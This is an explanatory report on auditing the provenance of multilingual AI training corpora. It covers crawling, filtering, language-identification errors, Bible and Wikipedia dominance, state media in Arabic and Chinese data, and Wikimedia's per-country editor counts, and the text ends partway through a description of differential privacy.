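# Who writes the text that stands in for a culture in AI training data

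## How a body of text comes to stand for a culture

A language model is a computer program that learns which words tend to follow which by processing a very large amount of text. *Lost in Translation* (Nicholas and Bhatia, 2023), a primer on how these models handle languages other than English, gives the example of an unfinished sentence about a bad student who used to skip something. A trained model gives "class" a high probability of coming next, "rope" a low one and "clamoring" one close to zero. The text a model learns from is called its training corpus. Unless a chatbot looks something up while answering, what it writes about Peruvian cooking or Korean holidays comes from its training, and most of that comes from the corpus.

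Developers who want a model to suit a particular country usually add text in that country's language, and they often treat this text as representative of the language's speakers. But much of the text in a small language may come from emigrants, learners, missionaries, governments, a handful of volunteers, or translation software. To judge whether the text represents the speakers, an auditor has to reconstruct its provenance, meaning who wrote it, where, how and for whom, and how it reached the corpus.

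### From web pages to a corpus

Many training corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that a nonprofit of the same name updates roughly every month. Its crawler downloads pages from a list of known addresses, called seeds, and follows their links to other pages. The October 2026 archive holds 2.16 billion pages. Each crawl is only a sample of the web, according to Common Crawl's statistics page, and the staff try to make every sample representative and diverse. In *Q2 2026 Update*, the foundation's director, Skrenta (2026), describes the aim as a dataset representative of the open web in "Language, Community, and Culture". But even a perfect sample of the web would leave out everyone who doesn't write on it.

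A crawl needs a lot of processing before anyone trains a model on it. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps in detail. The team turned 96 crawls into a corpus of 5 billion documents in more than 1,000 languages. Most of them worked at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets.

They first removed adult sites by address and stripped the remaining pages down to plain text. They set aside the roughly 40% of documents in English, for which they already had a separate dataset. Next came language identification. A classifier examines short runs of characters and gives each document a language label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The team threw out documents that scored below a cut-off, which they set for each language at

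max{0.3, min{0.9, median − σ}},

where the median and the standard deviation σ describe the scores of all documents with that label. Then they removed duplicates, by grouping near-identical documents and keeping one from each group.

The team then filtered the text using rules of thumb about form, such as how often words repeat or how many lines end in punctuation. Each rule needs a threshold that suits the language. For one set of rules, the team chose the threshold that would discard exactly a tenth of the language's Wikipedia, so an edition full of bot-written stubs would shift the standard for all other text in that language. Finally, the team repeated some documents in training. Those with a moderate number of copies on the web had passed the filters most often, so the team repeated them up to ten times and included documents with no duplicates or very many duplicates only once.

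Penedo and colleagues tested these choices by training small models in nine languages on differently processed data and comparing their scores on standard tests. Authorship plays no part in the processing or the testing, so a page by a schoolteacher in Dodoma and a machine translation of an American shopping site go through the same filters.

Text in small languages comes from a narrow range of sources. FineWeb2 covers 1,868 language-script pairs, and in 70% of them more than half the documents come from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia.

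### How Wikipedia works

Wikipedia is a family of separate encyclopedias, with 342 language editions and more than 66 million articles in late 2025, according to Seets, Lieb and Smith (2026), in *Wikipedia at 25*. Each edition has its own editors, who decide what to write about, so the smaller editions are not translations of the English one. Most editors are volunteers, and almost anyone can become one, with or without an account. Administrators are editors who can also delete pages, lock them against changes and block accounts in their edition. Bots, which are accounts that create or edit pages by program, made nearly 40% of edits in 2024. Their owners normally have to register them as bots.

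Wikipedia's human workforce is small. Seets and colleagues report a little over 600,000 active users, meaning people with an account who made at least one edit in the past 30 days. About 45% of them work on the English edition, and the other editions average about a thousand each. An edition's article count is a poor guide to how many people write it. The edition in Cebuano, a language of the southern Philippines, has the second-most articles but relatively few active users, because a program by the linguist Sverker Johansson created articles there in bulk.

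Wikipedia is the easiest part of a corpus to audit because every article has a public history that lists each change, its time and the account responsible. In *Learning From Arabic Corpora But Not Always From Arabic Speakers*, Alshahrani, Wali and Matthews (2022) used these records to document automatic page creation and unsupervised translation from English in the Egyptian Arabic edition, and noted that many other corpora have no comparable records.

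### The inference from text to people

Much multilingual work is based on the reasoning that text in language L is the speech of L's speakers, so a model that learns from it will pick up their culture. Developers seldom state this reasoning in full, but *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found it across policy reports and company statements about "sovereign" models, which domestic institutions build from local data to reflect their own country. India's BharatGen project stresses training on Indian datasets to represent the country's many languages, and Singapore's SEA-LION project claims to embed Southeast Asian cultural knowledge. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told a government summit in 2024 that sovereign AI "codifies your culture, your society's intelligence, your common sense, your history".

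Researchers who use language as a stand-in for culture know that the two differ. The appendix to *CultureLLM* (2024) concedes that language is only part of culture, but defends the practice because cultural boundaries are fluid and most tests sort their questions by language. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) gives a simpler reason, which is that every question has a language, while the asker's country, health system and beliefs usually go unstated. These reasons explain why language is a convenient proxy, but not how good a proxy it is. A survey of the field, *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (2024), found no study that engaged critically with what social scientists have written about culture.

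*Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) reports that models draw on a different cultural context when the same question is asked in a different language, so text in a language does carry some cultural context, though it may not carry enough. Chae and colleagues put questions from naturalisation tests, school exams and similar sources to ten models in six languages. The Chinese model Qwen2-72B came first in Chinese, with 85%. But in Korean, GPT-4o scored 88% against 72% for HyperClovaX, which the Korean company Naver trained mainly on Korean text, and a Nordic model did far worse in Norwegian than models from France and China. The Nordic model was also many times smaller than those two, and all of these systems are now several generations old. The results show that local text does not guarantee local knowledge, but they don't rule out that it helps.

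Another test holds the language constant. Karmim, Pino and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation*, wrote more than 23,000 multiple-choice questions from Wikipedia articles about 20 Latin American countries, and a comparable set about Spain. When tested in Spanish, every model did better on the questions about Spain. GPT-4.1-mini scored 88.0% on Spain and 81.5% on Spanish-speaking Latin America, while Mistral-large had a gap of about two points. The two sets may differ in difficulty, which would also push all the models' scores the same way, so the size of the gap is less reliable than its direction.

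Even a national project may train its model on shared datasets. *EngGPT2* (2026), which its developers describe as sovereign, was trained partly on FineWeb2's German, French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish text.

### Where the chain can break

Several stages of selection separate a people from a corpus in their language. Only some speakers are online, and only some of those publish. A crawler reaches part of what they publish, and processing removes some of that. The corpus can also include text that no speaker of the language wrote.

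That last case is the most basic failure. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) used software to translate one sample of 155 million English documents into 36 languages. The result, about 4.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), is the largest open training corpus so far for many of Europe's smaller languages. Its topics and opinions are still those of English web pages.

People who are online may still be unable to reach the sites where text accumulates. Mandarin has the second-most speakers of any language, but its Wikipedia ranks eighth in page views. The authorities in mainland China blocked the site in April 2019, and readers there have had no regular access since.

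Far fewer people publish than read. Wikipedia gets about 508 million views a day, but only about 600,000 active users edit it in a month. People who write may choose a language other than their own, and nobody is sure how often they do. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* lists English as the language of 49.5% of websites in August 2026 and Spanish as the language of 6.0%. OBDILCI's *MECILDI V1 FIRST RUN ON TRANCO SERIES* (2026), which allows for sites in several languages, puts English at only 22% of pages on a sample of the million most visited sites. The first figure is a share of sites and the second a share of pages, but an auditor's baseline for "the web" will differ greatly depending on which one they use.

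The pages a crawler reaches depend heavily on the addresses it starts from. Common Crawl's coverage dropped in early 2015, when a steady supply of donated addresses stopped. The foundation has since asked native speakers to check the links that volunteers contribute for less common languages.

Processing can remove most of what is left. In the FineWeb2 experiments, the best-scoring cut-off for Swahili discarded almost 65% of the documents that the classifier had labelled Swahili. Many of those were probably in another language, but nobody can say how many, because the classifiers are weak on ordinary web text. For *CommonLID* (2026), Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues had native speakers label web text line by line in 109 language varieties. GlotLID, the classifier that FineWeb2 relies on, scored 68.6 out of 100 on this text and 96.5 on a standard set of clean, professionally translated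 sentences, though the two sets cover different languages. For most rare languages, GlotLID was trained on religious text, and it tends to favour religious pages when it sorts the web, which is partly why the Bible makes up so much of the finished corpora. Processing can also leave in too much. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) reports that 17.3% of an earlier Somali corpus, released as "cleaned", consisted of exact duplicates, so some authors' work is counted several times.

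### Which people?

These losses can't be measured until someone specifies the target population, the group the text should represent. It might be a language's native speakers, everyone who speaks it, the residents of a country, or the members of an ethnic group. The choice can change whether the same corpus counts as representative.

Instituto Cervantes' *El español* (2025), the yearbook of Spain's language institute, counts 519 million native Spanish speakers, 92 million people with limited command of the language and nearly 25 million learners, or 636 million in all. Monreal (2026), in *El español supera los 640 millones de usuarios potenciales*, reports that this year's total has passed 640 million. One native speaker in ten lives outside the Spanish-speaking countries, so the native speakers of Spanish are not the same group as the residents of those countries. The residents also differ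 in language. Grandury (2024), in *The #Somos600M Project*, points out that Spanish is official in 22 countries, some of which share it with unrelated languages such as Quechua and Basque. No amount of Spanish text will show how Quechua speakers talk among themselves. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) addresses a milder form of the problem in Portuguese with a corpus built for Portugal alone, because general collections do not separate regional varieties.

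Most Swahili speakers are not native speakers. About 5.3 million people speak it as a first language and some 92 million as a second. Tanzania, where Swahili is the national language, has well over a hundred other languages. A corpus that represented all Swahili speakers would contain roughly 17 second-language writers for every native one, so an auditor would be wrong to count non-native authorship as a defect. But if the corpus is meant to represent the Swahili people, an ethnic group of the East African coast, that same text would be almost entirely written by outsiders.

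With Arabic, it is unclear what counts as the language. People across the Arab world write Modern Standard Arabic but grow up speaking Egyptian, Moroccan or another variety. Wikipedia has separate editions in Modern Standard, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. The Egyptian edition, which looks like the obvious source for Egyptians, is the one in which Alshahrani and colleagues found the unsupervised translations. Native speakers also disagree about the boundaries between varieties. In the CommonLID project, 2,043 lines of text received two conflicting language labels, and for 1,218 of them both labels were kinds of Arabic. Arabic doesn't identify an ethnic group either, since many Kurds and Berbers also write in it. One culture can also use several languages, as *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) notes of the Nordic countries.

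### Three senses of "represents"

A corpus can represent its target population by authorship, coverage or agreement, and people who argue about whether it does often mean different things by "represent".

Authorship is proportional when each group writes about as much of the text as its share of the population would suggest. The representation ratio, R = a / p, measures this, where a is the group's share of the authors (or of the text) and p is its share of the target population. A value of 1 is proportional. Small gaps at successive steps, such as getting online and publishing, multiply. Suppose half of a language's speakers live in rural areas, and 30% of them are online, compared with 70% of urban speakers. Rural speakers then make up 30% of the speakers online, a ratio of 0.6. If 1% of rural speakers online publish anything, compared with 3% of urban speakers online, then even before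 a crawler collects any text, the rural share of authors falls to 12.5% and R to 0.25.

Coverage means that the text deals with the people's places, work, food, law and history. The questions about Latin America and Spain test coverage indirectly, through what models have learned. Agreement means that the opinions in the text match the population's. An auditor can check this only against something outside the corpus, such as a survey.

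Text can describe a culture, come from its members or reflect their views without doing all three. A bot that writes a Wikipedia stub on every village in a province adds text about the province but none by its residents. Residents may write most of a Wikipedia edition and fill it with articles on foreign football and film. Government-scripted news can come from local journalists and describe local events in detail, but still misreport what their neighbours think.

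### The questions of an audit

An audit goes through the following questions, roughly in this order, because the answer to each narrows the next.

1. Which population is the text supposed to represent, and in which of the three senses?
2. What sources make up the language's text, and how much does each contribute?
3. Where do the authors live, and who are they?
4. Which of them are residents, and which are emigrants, learners or outsiders?
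5. How much of the language's Wikipedia did bots or translation software write?
6. Who controls that edition, and can other editors overrule them?
7. How much of the remaining web text is machine translation?
8. Which texts go back to a government or to media under its direction?
9. Once all this is known, how far does the text represent the target population?
10. What provenance can developers record for the next auditor, and what can anyone learn about a corpus that its owner keeps closed?

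## Listing the sources of a language's text

After choosing a target population, an auditor lists the websites and collections that supply the language's text and measures how much comes from each. Most web corpora keep the address of every document, so as a first pass the auditor can group the documents by domain (the site's name within the address), sort the domains by size, and label the largest by hand as news, government, religion, shopping and so on.

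In some corpora, labelling a small share of the sites is enough to identify the source of most of the text. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) examines OpenWebText, a collection of pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to and voted up. It reports that 1% of the corpus's 311,000 domains supply 75% of the documents, and that the most common sites are British and American news outlets. In other corpora, the text is spread across so many sites that labelling the largest ones leaves most of it unexplained.

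### Documents, tokens and repeats

A source's share depends on the unit. Counting documents gives a two-line stub the same weight as a long essay. Counting tokens measures the amount of text, but the training mix can differ from that too, because developers often use some sources several times and others once. If a source holds a share s of the tokens, and the developers go through it k times and through everything else once, its share of the training text is

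ks / (ks + 1 − s).

Take an invented language whose Wikipedia consists mostly of short stubs. The developers use Wikipedia five times and the rest once.

| Source | Documents | Tokens | Tokens after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 20,000 (20%) | 2 million (5%) | 10 million (20.8%) |
| Religious sites | 5,000 (5%) | 8 million (20%) | 8 million (16.7%) |
| All other sites | 75,000 (75%) | 30 million (75%) | 30 million (62.5%) |

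Wikipedia makes up a fifth of the documents but a twentieth of the tokens, and repeating its text raises its share of the training text to a fifth. If one bot wrote all the stubs, it would have written a fifth of what the model learns from.

The weights are sometimes hard to work out. In FineWeb2 they vary by document, so an auditor has to add up each document's repeats. Some developers also cap the number of documents per language. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), a machine translation project covering 1,600 languages, randomly samples at most 50,000 documents per language from larger corpora. This keeps each source's share roughly the same, but a source with 0.04% of a language's documents would shrink to about 20.

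### Large languages and small ones

According to *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, government domains supply 1.65% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, a multilingual corpus made from five web collections. That is about 41 times as much as Chinese Wikipedia, which supplies about 0.04%. The sites of Baidu, the Chinese company that runs the nearest equivalent to Wikipedia, supply about 0.1%. An auditor who studied only these well-known sources would miss some 98% of the documents. Wikipedia may still have more influence on a finished Chinese model than these figures suggest, since many developers train on a complete copy of it alongside the crawl.

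In small languages, by contrast, a few sites often supply most of the text. Penedo and colleagues averaged each domain's share of the documents across the small languages in FineWeb2 and labelled the most common domains by hand. Their list has four domains for Wikipedia and its sister projects and about 40 for Bible-related sites. Together, these sites supply over half the documents in 70% of the corpus's language-script pairs. The Bible accounts for most of that, and Wikipedia is a small part of the text in most languages. The total may be too low because it leaves out religious pages on unlisted sites. But about a third of the pairs have no more than 100 documents, so a few Bible chapters are enough to put them over half.

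Bible translations are plentiful because churches and missions have produced them for so long. Of the collections *The eBible Corpus* (2023) describes, the largest has more than 4,000 translations in over 1,600 languages. But each translation is short for training data. *How to Adapt Your Pretrained Multilingual Model to 1600 Languages* (2021) reports that 86% of the translations in that collection lack the Old Testament. The New Testament has about 8,000 verses, which came to about 402,000 tokens per language in the 30 languages the study used, whereas the Mandarin part of FineWeb2 has 544 billion words.

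The translators of these texts are harder to identify than the publishers. The publishers on Penedo's list include national Bible societies, the Jehovah's Witnesses, the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, and sites devoted to Papua New Guinea and the Torres Strait. *Relationship of the language distance to English ability of a country* (2022) attributes the translations to missionary linguists, who translated "sense-for-sense" to convey the message accurately. But that is a passing remark in a paper on another subject, and native speakers also translate and revise Bibles, so the auditor has to look up each edition to find out who translated it.

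Any translator chooses the words but not the content. A New Testament in a Papuan language is evidence of the language's grammar and vocabulary, but its places, food and laws are those of the ancient Mediterranean, so its coverage, as defined earlier, is close to nil. Agreement may be better, since many people in a Christian community believe what the text teaches.

This hasn't changed much in newer work. *Omnilingual MT* uses Bible texts as one of its main sources of translated sentences for both training and testing. It also draws on SMOL, a set of non-religious sentences and short documents that people translated from English into more than 100 languages.

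### What one Arabic corpus contains

Larger languages have more varied sources, and listing them can reveal unexpected authors. In *A Large and Diverse Arabic Corpus for Large Language Models*, Ali, Siddiqui and colleagues (2022) gathered 500 GB of cleaned Arabic text from 20 sources and trained a model on it. About 90% of the text is general web crawl, and the rest comes from smaller collections with known origins.

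One source is the English Wikipedia, which the team translated into Arabic with software. It takes up 13 GB, almost twice the 6.6 GB of the Arabic Wikipedia. Another 9.1 GB consists of United Nations documents, which translators had turned from English into Arabic, and subtitles for educational videos. So the corpus has over three times as much text from these two collections as from the Arabic Wikipedia, which Arabic-speaking volunteers wrote.

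News is more mixed. The largest news collection, at 15 GB, comes from ten news outlets in eight Arab countries. A 4.5 GB collection of 3.5 million articles combines North African news sites with foreign broadcasters. It has 344,011 articles from Iran's Al-Alam, 117,261 from Germany's Deutsche Welle, 113,557 from CNN Arabic and 57,238 from RT Arabic, the Arabic service of Russia's state broadcaster. RT makes up only 1.6% of that collection, but it is the largest source in a third, smaller collection, with 368,920 of 907,103 documents. The two sets of RT articles may overlap, so adding them could count some articles twice.

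Many of these broadcasters' writers are presumably native Arabic speakers, but their editors and owners are elsewhere. This matters more for agreement than for authorship.

A document count can badly misrepresent how much text each source contributes. In Ali and colleagues' summary table for this corpus, a collection of web articles called OSAC accounts for 35% of the documents but 0.05% of the text. The document column evidently counts files, since it lists the whole Arabic Wikipedia as 12 documents.

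### Why an address does not identify an author

RT Arabic and CNN Arabic both publish under ".com", which isn't tied to any country. Country suffixes such as ".uk" are more informative, but few sites have them, and foreigners can register many of them. Alkompis, an Arabic news site in Ali's corpus, has a Swedish suffix, which correctly places the publisher in Sweden but doesn't show whether a given writer grew up in Stockholm or Damascus. Blogging platforms such as Tumblr and Medium put thousands of unrelated authors under a single domain. A newspaper's domain may contain agency reports, readers' letters and advertisements as well as its staff's work.

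*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) measured how often a web address's country suffix can be used to locate a site. The study covered 10.3 million websites in English with an "about" page, where the owners describe themselves. Country suffixes located only 10.38% of the sites, while software that recognises place names found at least one country on the "about" pages of 63.2%. In a manual check of 200 pages, the most frequently mentioned country was where the site was based in about 79% of the cases with a country.

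The pages also showed who was writing. About three quarters of the sites belonged to organisations, and among individuals the most common occupations were in the arts, media and design. This information is much more than a domain name shows, but the method works only for sites whose owners say who they are, and the team built its tools for English.

Two of CulturaX's five component collections lack reliable web addresses, so the Chinese domain shares above describe only 141.1 million of 189.5 million documents. An auditor can still calculate bounds for the government share. Government sites supply about 2.3 million of the documents with addresses, so their share of the whole is 1.2% if they supply none of the others and 27% if they supply all of them. The upper bound is implausible, because the documents without addresses come from earlier releases of one of the same crawls. But publishing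 the range is more honest than applying the 1.65% share among documents with addresses to the whole collection.

An auditor may be able to recover a missing address by searching for distinctive sentences in another copy of the crawl. Failing that, the auditor can compare the text with collections of known origin. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) studied African American Language, the variety of English that many Black Americans speak, in C4, a large English corpus made from Common Crawl. They compared documents that a classifier had marked as containing this variety with a collection of hip-hop lyrics, and about 12% of the documents shared a run of eight tokens with a known lyric. The method misses some songs because the lyric collection was incomplete and spellings vary, and it also catches pages that merely quote a line. Researchers use similar matching to trace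 text to state media.

### Text under the wrong language label

All these counts rely on correct language labels. According to Ortiz Suarez and colleagues, a 2022 audit by Kreutzer and colleagues found that the automatic labels in many large datasets were inaccurate. Mislabelling affects small languages most, and later work explains why.

The main reason is arithmetic. Let x be the language's true share of the web, recall the fraction of its pages that the classifier finds, and f the false-positive rate, meaning the fraction of all other pages that wrongly get its label. The precision, or the fraction of labelled pages that really are in the language, is then

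x · recall / (x · recall + (1 − x) · f).

Suppose a crawl of 100 million pages has 1,000 in the language, and the classifier finds 950 of them. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues measured an average false-positive rate of 0.006% for GlotLID across 1,351 languages. At that rate, the classifier would also mislabel 6,000 pages from other languages, so only 14% of the labelled pages would be correct. The same error rate would hardly matter for French, which has far more pages.

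Real corpora can be worse than the example. Penedo and colleagues asked native speakers to check 2,000 documents in each of three languages. Only 2.1% of the documents labelled Gilaki, a language of northern Iran, were in Gilaki, and 1.75% of those labelled Moroccan Arabic were in Moroccan Arabic. For Bavarian, the figure was 69%. The team then kept only documents that contained at least one word typical of the language or had a web address that pointed to it. The share in the right language rose to 95% for Bavarian and 27% for Gilaki, but only to 4% for Moroccan Arabic. FineWeb2 has 2.4 million documents labelled Moroccan Arabic. If the sample is typical, fewer than 100,000 of them are in that language.

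A poor Wikipedia can weaken the filters used to identify a language's text. Penedo's team at first had 2 terabytes of text labelled Dagbani, a language with about a million native speakers. Most of it was English and German. A filter that required common Dagbani words should have removed it, but its word list came from the Dagbani Wikipedia, where editors had pasted in English articles to translate later. The list therefore contained English words. After the team cleaned the Wikipedia text and made a new list, the filter removed over 99% of the text labelled Dagbani.

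Classifiers also make the opposite error and exclude text by real speakers. *ConLID* (2025) found that most misclassified text is labelled as a language with far more data, and that classifiers generalise worse when all their training text for a language comes from one kind of source. Chimborazo Highland Quichua, a language of Ecuador, was mistaken for 15 other languages. A blog that a speaker writes in Quichua may therefore be labelled as another language, while the Quichua Bible, which resembles the classifiers' training text, is labelled correctly.

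### Whose pages survive the quality filters

After language identification, many developers apply a quality filter. One common type is a classifier that learns to tell trusted text, such as Wikipedia and books, from random web pages. It then scores every page by its resemblance to the trusted text. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the filter OpenAI used for GPT-3, its 2020 model, and ran it on 910,000 articles from newspapers at 1,410 American high schools. Articles from larger schools, and from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas, tended to score higher.

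Subject and style also affected the score. In opinion pieces, writing about the president and elections raised it by 35 percentage points compared with writing about food, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered it by 5. A filter can therefore disadvantage a group whose members write less formally or about different subjects, even if it detects nothing about who they are. The schools were not a random sample, and the study had data on their neighbourhoods, not on individual students.

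Lucy and colleagues tested ten filters, some for quality and some for English, on the websites whose owners they had identified. Nearly all the filters kept a larger share of pages by individuals than of pages by organisations, though the team had expected the reverse because organisations can afford editors. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower on the quality classifiers. The clearest geographic effect came from language identification. One classifier was 2.4 times as likely to remove an English page from East Asia as one from Northern Europe, partly because Asian sites often put English next to another language. The cut-off in that test removed only about 5% of all pages, so most East Asian pages were kept. The team found no significant link between a country's scores and its GDP.

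In a more recent study, Deas and colleagues tested 16 filters and found that 13 were more likely to remove African American Language than the English the researchers associate with white Americans. A classifier detected African American Language in at most 0.18% of documents in each of the 12 corpora they examined, and in 0.0009% of documents in the most strictly filtered one. Filters can't fully explain this scarcity. Most of them scored transcripts of everyday conversation higher than lyrics or tweets, but such transcripts are rare online.

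Even the text that remained was often not by the people it seemed to come from. Three native speakers of African American Language judged a sample from C4. Of the texts where they saw features of the dialect, they thought 51% were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of those looked machine-made to them, and others came from companies imitating the style on social media. These are three people's impressions, but they show that counting dialect features would overstate how much the community wrote.

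Filters also affect which people are mentioned in the text that remains. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) examined sentences from Common Crawl that at least one of four filters had flagged as harmful. One filter, a list of sexual terms that C4's developers had used, flagged 77% of the sentences that mention transgender people and 49% of those that mention people who are not transgender. It flagged 99% of the sentences that mention Central Americans, while a filter trained on abusive Reddit posts flagged 0.4% of them. Two annotators would have kept 88.5% of the flagged sentences they read. These results concern the people mentioned in the text, who may not have written it.

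These four studies all use English text. For other languages, an auditor can run a simpler test wherever developers publish their data from before filtering, as Penedo and colleagues did for FineWeb2. The auditor counts the domains before and after filtering, then divides each source's share after by its share before. A result of 0.5 for local forums would mean that the filters had halved the forums' share of the language's text.

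## Finding out where Wikipedia's editors live and who they are

Wikipedia's public page histories show which account made each edit, but editors don't have to reveal anything about themselves. An auditor's two main sources on where editors live and who they are both come from the Wikimedia Foundation, the American nonprofit that runs Wikipedia's servers. One is a monthly count of editors by country, and the other is Community Insights, an editor survey the Foundation runs every two years.

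### The monthly count

The Wikimedia Foundation infers an editor's country from the IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. According to its *Data Platform/Data Lake/Edits/Geoeditors/Public*, its monthly file of editor counts has a line for each combination of language edition, country and activity level. Active editors made 5 to 99 edits that month, and very active editors made 100 or more. Each line gives the number of editors as a range, such as 11 to 20. The Foundation removes all the bots it can identify.

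It also leaves out any edition in which fewer than three people made at least five edits that month. A developer noted in *Make aggregate data on editors per country per wiki publicly available*, a discussion on Phabricator, the site where Wikimedia's programmers plan their work, that only about 160 Wikipedias met this minimum in 2016. Many of the smallest languages therefore have no country figures.

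The counts for individual countries add up to too many people. *Wikistats "Active Editors by Country" does not follow definition for active editors* (kzimmerman, 2024) adds up the English edition's country figures for January 2024 and gets about 62,000, though the Foundation's own total was 41,000 active editors. The country counts include people who edit without an account, which probably explains part of the excess. Someone who edits both with and without an account in the same month appears twice, and someone whose internet provider keeps changing their IP address could appear several times. People who share an address, as many do in schools and internet cafés, are undercounted. The country counts may also include people who edited only discussion or policy pages, as a developer on Wikimedia Phabricator had proposed. Shared and changing addresses are probably more common in some countries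 than in others, which would distort each country's share of editors.

### Why the Foundation publishes ranges

Exact counts would make it easier to infer where individual editors live. Anyone can use Wikipedia's public edit histories to list the accounts that made 100 or more edits in an edition last month. If the Foundation reported that most of them were in Argentina, any account on the list would probably belong to someone in Argentina.

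Reporting the number of editors in each country as a range makes a guess about where an editor lives less certain. In the Wikimedia Phabricator discussion, a Foundation developer gave the example of an edition with 30 to 39 editors in Mexico and 10 to 19 in each of four other countries. The chance that an editor picked at random lives in Mexico is at least 30 / (30 + 4 × 19), or 28%, and at most 39 / (39 + 4 × 10), or 49%.

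But ranges don't always hide where editors live. If an edition has 11 active editors and the range for one country is 11 to 20, all 11 live there. If only one editor has joined since last month and one country has moved up a range, the new editor lives in that country. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that an attacker could create just enough accounts in a country to bring its count to the top of a range, then wait for a real editor to push it into the next one.

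The Foundation's legal and security staff accepted these risks. The colleague who had been requesting the data since 2014 argued that local groups needed it to see whether their communities were growing, and that this need far outweighed the chance that a determined attacker would learn someone's country.

### The representation ratio for Spanish

With these counts, an auditor can calculate each country's representation ratio, R, by dividing its share of the editors by its share of the speakers.

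Smallbones tabulated the first public data in *How many people edit in your favorite language?*, written for *The Signpost*, a newspaper that Wikipedia editors write about the project. In September 2019, Spain had at least 211 very active editors of the Spanish edition, or 35.9% of those reported, and Mexico had at least 71, or 12.1%. These figures are out of date, so an auditor should apply the same method to the latest monthly file.

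The auditor also needs the number of speakers. In round figures, there were 480 million native speakers of Spanish in 2019, with about 120 million in Mexico and 43 million in Spain. But the Foundation leaves Venezuela and Cuba out of the file to protect editors there, so the auditor has to subtract their 40 million or so speakers too. (It also leaves out Equatorial Guinea, which has too few speakers to matter here.) Of the remaining 440 million, Spain has 9.8% and Mexico 27.3%, so

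R(Spain) = 35.9 / 9.8 = 3.7

R(Mexico) = 12.1 / 27.3 = 0.44.

Spain had about eight times as many very active editors per native speaker as Mexico. An auditor who forgot to subtract Venezuelans and Cubans from the speaker population would get ratios 9% too high for every country, because those speakers could never be counted as editors.

Smallbones calculated the percentages from the lower end of each range, which favours countries with many editors. Spain's true number can't be more than 4% above 211, but a country listed with one editor might have ten. A country's share is lowest if its own count is at the bottom of its range and every other country's is at the top, and highest if the reverse is true. The table gives both shares for six countries. It assumes that about 25 countries missing from Smallbones's list had 1 to 10 very active editors each, as the totals imply.

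| Country | Native speakers, millions (rough) | Very active editors | R from lower ends | Possible range of R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 43 | 211–220 | 3.7 | 2.3–3.8 |
| Argentina | 44 | 101–110 | 1.7 | 1.1–1.8 |
| Mexico | 120 | 71–80 | 0.44 | 0.28–0.49 |
| United States | 42 | 11–20 | 0.20 | 0.13–0.35 |
| Uruguay | 3.4 | 11–20 | 2.4 | 1.5–4.3 |
| Dominican Republic | 10 | 1–10 | 0.07 | 0.05–0.74 |

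Spain was over-represented and Mexico under-represented whatever the exact counts were, but the Dominican Republic's editors could have been anywhere from almost absent to nearly proportional. An auditor can narrow this range by using the larger group of people who made 5 to 99 edits. The Dominican Republic had 101 to 110 of the roughly 11,000 reported, which gives a ratio between 0.35 and 0.44. But these less active editors probably write much less of the text.

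The low ratio for the United States may only mean that many of its Spanish speakers prefer to edit in English. At least 1,881 people in the country were very active on the English edition that month.

In English, the ranking of countries by number of editors follows the number of native speakers much more closely. The United States, Britain, Canada and Australia have the most native speakers and also had the most very active editors, in the same order. India came next, with 4.4% of the very active editors and 8.5% of the active ones. Few Indians speak English as a first language, so India is greatly over-represented relative to its share of native speakers. Its ratio of editors to speakers would be far lower if speakers included everyone who uses English.

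### The countries left out

The first public release left out 30 countries, including China, Russia, Saudi Arabia, Iran, Egypt, Turkey and Vietnam. Developers chose the 30 by combining the worst performers in Reporters Without Borders' press freedom ranking and Freedom House's internet freedom ranking. The Foundation now keeps a Country and Territory Protection List for such cases.

The list is meant to protect editors whose governments might punish them for what they write. But it also removes the data for the countries that auditors have most reason to examine. State pressure can drive people away from an edition or change what they dare to write, and an auditor can't tell from the public counts whether either has happened.

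For languages such as Persian, Turkish, Vietnamese and Kazakh, the file omits the country where most speakers live, so the remaining figures are easy to misread. In September 2019, it showed 11 to 20 very active editors of the Persian edition in the United States but had no line for Iran. An auditor who calculated shares from these figures would conclude that people outside Iran write all of Persian Wikipedia. Egypt was also on the list of excluded countries, so the counts are of little help with the Egyptian Arabic edition.

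Publishing the missing figures would inform auditors and governments. An auditor who needs them could ask to work with the Foundation, which gives some outside researchers access to its internal data, but readers of the audit would then have to trust results they couldn't check.

Eight of the 30 countries were African, so outsiders can't calculate the continent's share from the public file. The Foundation can, and in August 2025 its chief communications officer, Anusha Alikhan, told the news site SciDev.Net that only 2% of Wikipedia's editors are from Africa. Africa has about 19% of the world's people, so the ratio of its editor share to its population share is roughly 0.1. The quotation, in *African science and tech 'missing' from Wikipedia* (2025), also includes a figure of 15 billion Wikipedia readers, nearly twice the world's population. That number is clearly garbled, so the 2% is only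 a rough guide. The 2% also covers all languages, and many African editors presumably write in English, French or Arabic, so an auditor can't use it to tell how many people in Nigeria write the Hausa or Yoruba edition.

### How noise protects individuals

The Foundation once made an exception for Russia. Members of the Russian Wikimedia community wanted to understand their own community better, so it released one year of counts for people editing Russian Wikipedia from Russia. It describes the method in the Wikimedia Foundation's *Russian editor information (2022-23)*. The technique is called differential privacy, and it works by adding random errors, or noise, to the counts:

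1. The Foundation sorted the accounts that edited from Russia each month into three groups: 1 to 4 edits, 5 to 99, and 100 or more. An account can be in only one group per month, so adding or removing one account changes one count by 1.
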